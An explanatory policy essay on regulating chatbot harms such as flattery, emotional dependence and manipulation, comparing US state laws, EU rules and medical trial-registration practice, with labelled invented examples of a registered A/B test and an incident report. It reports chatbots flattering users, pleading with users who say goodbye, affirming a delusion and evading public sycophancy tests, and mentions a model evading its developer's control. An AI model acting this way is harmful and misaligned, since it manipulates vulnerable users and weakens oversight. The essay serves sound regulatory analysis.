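Adam's Law covers every behaviour examined earlier. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or claiming to have emotions. The law also requires memory across conversations to be off by default and restricts advertising. But a company can comply without telling anyone how much these behaviours raised use.

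The law protects adults only where a company chooses not to determine users' ages and so must treat everyone as a child. It might not cover someone like Allan Brooks, an adult who spent weeks believing that ChatGPT had helped him break modern cryptography. JCOTS suggests that states focus on minors because a White House order of December 2025 discouraged state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, many of them modelled on SB 243.

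The frontier-model laws protect adults, but against different dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. Separate mental health crises in 10,000 chatbot users would not count as a single incident, even if the chatbot caused them all. CalMatters reports that large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office. Those assessments need not mention dependence.

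New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Davis Polk (2026), it requires companies to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped outside audits and lowered the fines. The Act may still become more useful, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But that office can't easily extend a law about catastrophes to cover flattery.

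The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, but the ban doesn't require companies to report anything. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) argues that regulators would struggle to prove purpose when a model's manipulative behaviour emerged from training. The ban makes proof a little easier by covering techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, as well as those with that objective.

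Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice lists "harmful manipulation" as one. Goutbeek points out that the text focuses on people who use AI to manipulate others, and that the duty depends on how much computing power went into the model. A small model can foster intense attachment without reaching the computing threshold. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is more promising, because one death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident. A suicide linked to ChatGPT could therefore be reportable under the AI Act but not under SB 53.

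Congress could override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from two House members that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine an override with a duty of care for AI companies. Neither appears to have become law. JCOTS also describes the SAFE BOTs Act, which would block state laws on the matters it covers. In return, children would get break reminders and crisis referrals, and the government would run a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health. The study would be valuable, but its results would arrive long after states had lost the power to legislate on those matters.

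### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission intends its Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive and deceptive design, including practices that exploit personal vulnerabilities. Goutbeek expected a proposal by the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on its text, so the Act is unlikely to bind companies for some years.

Goutbeek wants the Act to restrict advertising on chatbots that people use for emotional support, and to impose a duty of care wherever people use a chatbot this way, however it is marketed. A company could then not avoid the duty by calling its general assistant a productivity tool. The duty would ban chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye and require companies to let users take their data to a rival, which would make it easier to leave.

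The third proposal is an independent testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy five-star cars, so the ratings may not account for the whole difference. But a bad score can hurt sales, as it did for the Rover 100, which went out of production after its one-star rating.

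Testers who buy the product don't have to rely on the company to be honest. They can find out whether a chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye, but not how many more people return because of it. Dependence that takes months to form is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The Act would therefore also need to make companies report their own results.

### What medicine has tried

Drug companies also study products they profit from. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the versions in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the other 36, journals published only three as negative results and 11 in a form that made them look positive. The remaining 22 were not published. A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials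 had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

*Trial registration* makes this harder. Researchers publicly record a trial and its main outcome before it starts, so others can see if the trial goes unreported or the outcome changes. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded heart-disease trials in the United States. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, two of 25 did. Standard treatments had also improved, which makes it harder for a new one to show a benefit, but such a large drop suggests that some of the earlier successes came from choosing the outcome afterwards.

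Compliance has been much poorer. US law requires many trials to post results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of these trials had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. Someone also has to compare the registered plan with the reported results. When Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading journals, only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

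Medicine's other duty is *adverse-event reporting*. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts the drug was responsible. Paul Ma and colleagues (2015) found that about 10% of these reports arrived late, and that reports of deaths were more likely to be late. A bigger problem is that companies never hear about most side effects. In a review, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) estimated that the typical share of side effects that go unreported is 94%.

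Even incomplete reports have been useful. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn because of side effects and found that regulators had relied on individual case reports in 71% of the withdrawals. Such reports can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how common it is, so a chatbot regulator would need both registered tests and incident reports.

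### A registered product test

A company would register an A/B test of a chatbot before looking at the results. The entry would fix the harm measures, harm limit and end date, as in the measurement protocol. It would also describe the change being tested, list the measures of use and name the person who will decide on release. The company would have to report the results within 60 days of the end date, whether or not it released the new version. To protect product plans, the registry could keep the entry sealed until launch or for a year, as the US trial registry does for some unapproved medical devices.

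In this example with invented figures, a company with 100 million users, a tenth of whom pay $8 a month, makes its chatbot warmer. It tests the old and new versions on 400,000 users each for 12 weeks, and surveys 5,000 users in each group. Before the test, it sets a limit on how much the warmer version may increase the share of users with signs of dependence. The top of the plausible range for that increase must be below 0.05 percentage points.

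| Measure | Old version | New version | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned in the last week | 50.0% | 51.0% | +1.0 point (0.8 to 1.2) |
| Subscribers who renewed | 80.0% | 81.0% | +1.0 point (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Showed signs of dependence | 0.50% | 0.56% | +0.06 points (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Signs of dependence among the heaviest 1% of users before the test | 10.0% | 13.0% | +3.0 points (1.6 to 4.4) |
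| Weekly hours with friends and family | 8.0 | 7.9 | −0.1 hours (−0.3 to 0.1) |

The new version fails. If the company gave it to everyone, about 60,000 more people would show signs of dependence, half of them among the heaviest 1% of users. If the company held it back, it would lose 100,000 renewals, worth $9.6 million a year, or $160 for each person spared. A reader who saw only the first two rows would think the company had improved its product. Someone who saw only the third might not realise the company had a financial reason to release the new version.

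Measures of use and wellbeing can also diverge in experiments. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial of 3,532 participants in which people assigned to more frequent chatbot use reported a stronger desire to use the chatbot but no improvement in wellbeing.

Companies run too many A/B tests to register them all, so a registration duty could cover only tests that reach 100,000 users and change tone, memory, goodbyes, notifications or recommendations. A company might then divide a large change into small ones that each pass. To prevent this, the rule could require it to keep a random group of users on the old version for six months and report the combined effect of the changes. Georgetown Law proposes one useful test, in which companies compare short and long memory to see whether longer memory increases sycophancy.

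### A chatbot incident report

An incident report would describe one case, with enough technical detail for a regulator to connect it with others. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Hospital admission after three weeks of conversations that affirmed a delusion |
| Source and date | Complaint from a relative, 4 May; reported to the regulator 15 May |
| User | Adult aged 25 to 34; no name or exact location |
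| Product | Free app, version released 12 April, memory on |
| Experiment | User was in the group that received the warmer version |
| Company's detector | Flagged none of the 41 conversations |
| Similar complaints | 14 since release; three in the same number of days before it |
| Effect on use | Version raised weekly return visits by one point in testing |
| Action | Memory of the delusion removed; version under review |

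The jump from three complaints to 14 could reflect news coverage, so it would justify investigating but not drawing a conclusion. The entry about the detector matters because a company that reports only the cases its own system flags will miss those the system can't recognise. JCOTS therefore recommends that Virginia's public mental health services also record crises linked to digital products. Adam's Law requires companies to accept reports from outsiders and requires the Attorney General to open a complaints channel by 2028, but it doesn't impose a general duty on companies to pass on the reports they receive.

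Georgetown Law also proposes that companies notify users who received harmful flattery and give them examples. These notices could help people who still believe what the chatbot told them, though someone experiencing a delusion may need a clinician's help more than a notice.

### If findings become evidence

The most serious objection to reporting duties is that companies will stop studying harms. A company that studies a harm creates documents that plaintiffs can use to prove it knew, while a competitor that never studied it has no such documents. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research in the case that ended in its $18 billion settlement, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably cite that case when advising an AI company to study less.

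On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former researchers in Meta's virtual reality division, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research into harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He said a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of the claim.

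Meta rejected their account as a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in the division since 2022 on social issues, including youth safety, and that any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children's data. The number of studies is evidence against the claim that Meta stopped researching these issues altogether, but it doesn't show whether lawyers kept researchers away from the questions most likely to produce bad news.

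In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold documents containing its lawyers' advice to researchers about removing or limiting findings on harm to teenagers. Privilege doesn't cover advice that a client used to further a crime or fraud, and Williams found enough evidence to apply that exception. She did not find that Meta had committed fraud. Meta said that the discussions were routine and appropriate, and that it had not deleted any research findings.

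The objection is therefore plausible, but it applies mainly where research is optional. Drug companies keep running trials that might produce damaging evidence because they can't sell a new drug without them. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks a $2 million study has a 30% chance of finding serious harm, which would add $50 million to its legal costs. The company skips the study because its expected cost is 0.3 × $50 million + $2 million, or $17 million. If regulators would catch half of the companies that skip the study, the penalty would have to exceed $34 million to change that decision. If the law limited the extra legal cost to $10 million, the study's expected cost would fall to $5 million, and a penalty above $10 million would be enough.

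The most direct answer is to require companies to study harms, but a company can comply by running a study that is unlikely to find anything. Adam's Law requires a summary of "any evaluation" of each harm but sets no minimum size or length for the evaluation. Under the law, a company that uses only public tests must justify that choice. It should have to do more, because Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots often scored no worse on public tests for sycophancy. A regulator could instead specify the smallest increase in harm that the study must be able to detect.

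Protection for good-faith research would reduce the legal risk of studying harms honestly. A 2005 US law gives hospitals a version of this protection by keeping certain safety analyses out of most lawsuits. Copying it for AI companies would be risky, because a broad privilege could have hidden much of what the public now knows about Meta. Under a narrower rule, plaintiffs could not use a registered study to prove that the company knew of the harm during the first 90 days after the result, if the company published the study and acted on it. The rule would not protect false statements or keep the underlying facts out of court. Meta could not have used it for Project Mercury, because the company stopped that study and did not publish the pilot. Adverse-event rules for drugs offer milder protection by stating that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

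Whistleblower rules can expose findings that a company conceals, but they can't produce results from a study that nobody ran. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the frontier law extends whistleblower protection, but mainly to staff who report catastrophic dangers. The final RAISE Act has no such protection, and Adam's Law adds none. General California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, so a researcher who found that an AI product's new personality was lawful but made adults dependent would have much less protection. Lawmakers could close that gap by protecting anyone who tells a regulator that a company has withheld a registered result or failed to run a required study.

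### Letting outsiders use the data

Outside researchers can study harms that a company would rather not examine. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them apply for internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator vets the application and sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers must publish their results free of charge.

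The system for internal data opened only in October 2025, so there is little evidence about its effects. Platforms have resisted researchers' older right to study public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. It had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome.

The main problem for chatbots is coverage. Goutbeek warns that if the Commission designates ChatGPT because of its search feature, the duties may cover searches but not the conversations in which people become attached to the chatbot. Smaller companion apps would be exempt from this duty, as they are from the yearly audits. Lawmakers could extend the access rules to any chatbot with, say, a million users and let researchers request A/B test results, which are more useful than conversations for studying this conflict and reveal much less about users'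 private lives.

EU rules also discourage clinicians from studying how chatbots affect psychiatric patients. Clinicians might have to treat the chatbot as a medical device and seek approval, even though the same patients can already use it at home. Goutbeek proposes an exemption, on the principle that if people may lawfully use a chatbot for their wellbeing, researchers should be able to study that use.

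### Free-speech limits on reports

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak, including reporting duties. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments can usually require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

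In August 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement for online services to assess and reduce the risk that their designs would expose children to harmful material. It reasoned that the state was making companies judge which content was harmful. In September 2024, the same court ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

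The risk assessments in Adam's Law may face a similar challenge because they have companies evaluate psychological harm from a chatbot's replies. The state can answer that it is asking about a product's effects, and no court appears to have ruled on the point. A duty to report numbers should be safer, such as how many users in each group returned and how many met a specified clinical definition. These are factual questions, although a company might still dispute the definition. A company could more easily refuse to say whether its chatbot is emotionally harmful, because that calls for an opinion.

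### The privacy cost of looking for harm

To count users in distress, a company has to scan private conversations, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a parent or regulator will hear about it. False alarms are also common when the danger is rare. If 1,000 of a million child users are at imminent risk of self-harm, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will flag 900 children correctly and about 5,000 by mistake, so about 85% of the alarms will be false.

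Adam's Law partly allows for this. Lecher reports that companies must alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm, but the law's text gives companies a choice when the threat is credible and imminent. They can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so could seriously endanger the child, or they can give the child direct access to a crisis line. Once a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help the family learn what happened, but a leak would expose very sensitive data.

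Most reporting does not require anyone outside the company to read conversations, because an automated system can label them and keep only the labels, as OpenAI's did in the research with MIT. Regulators can suppress figures for groups so small that someone might recognise a user. When privacy law requires a company to delete a child's words, as Meta said it might have, the company can still record that a researcher heard an allegation of abuse, along with the date and the product involved.
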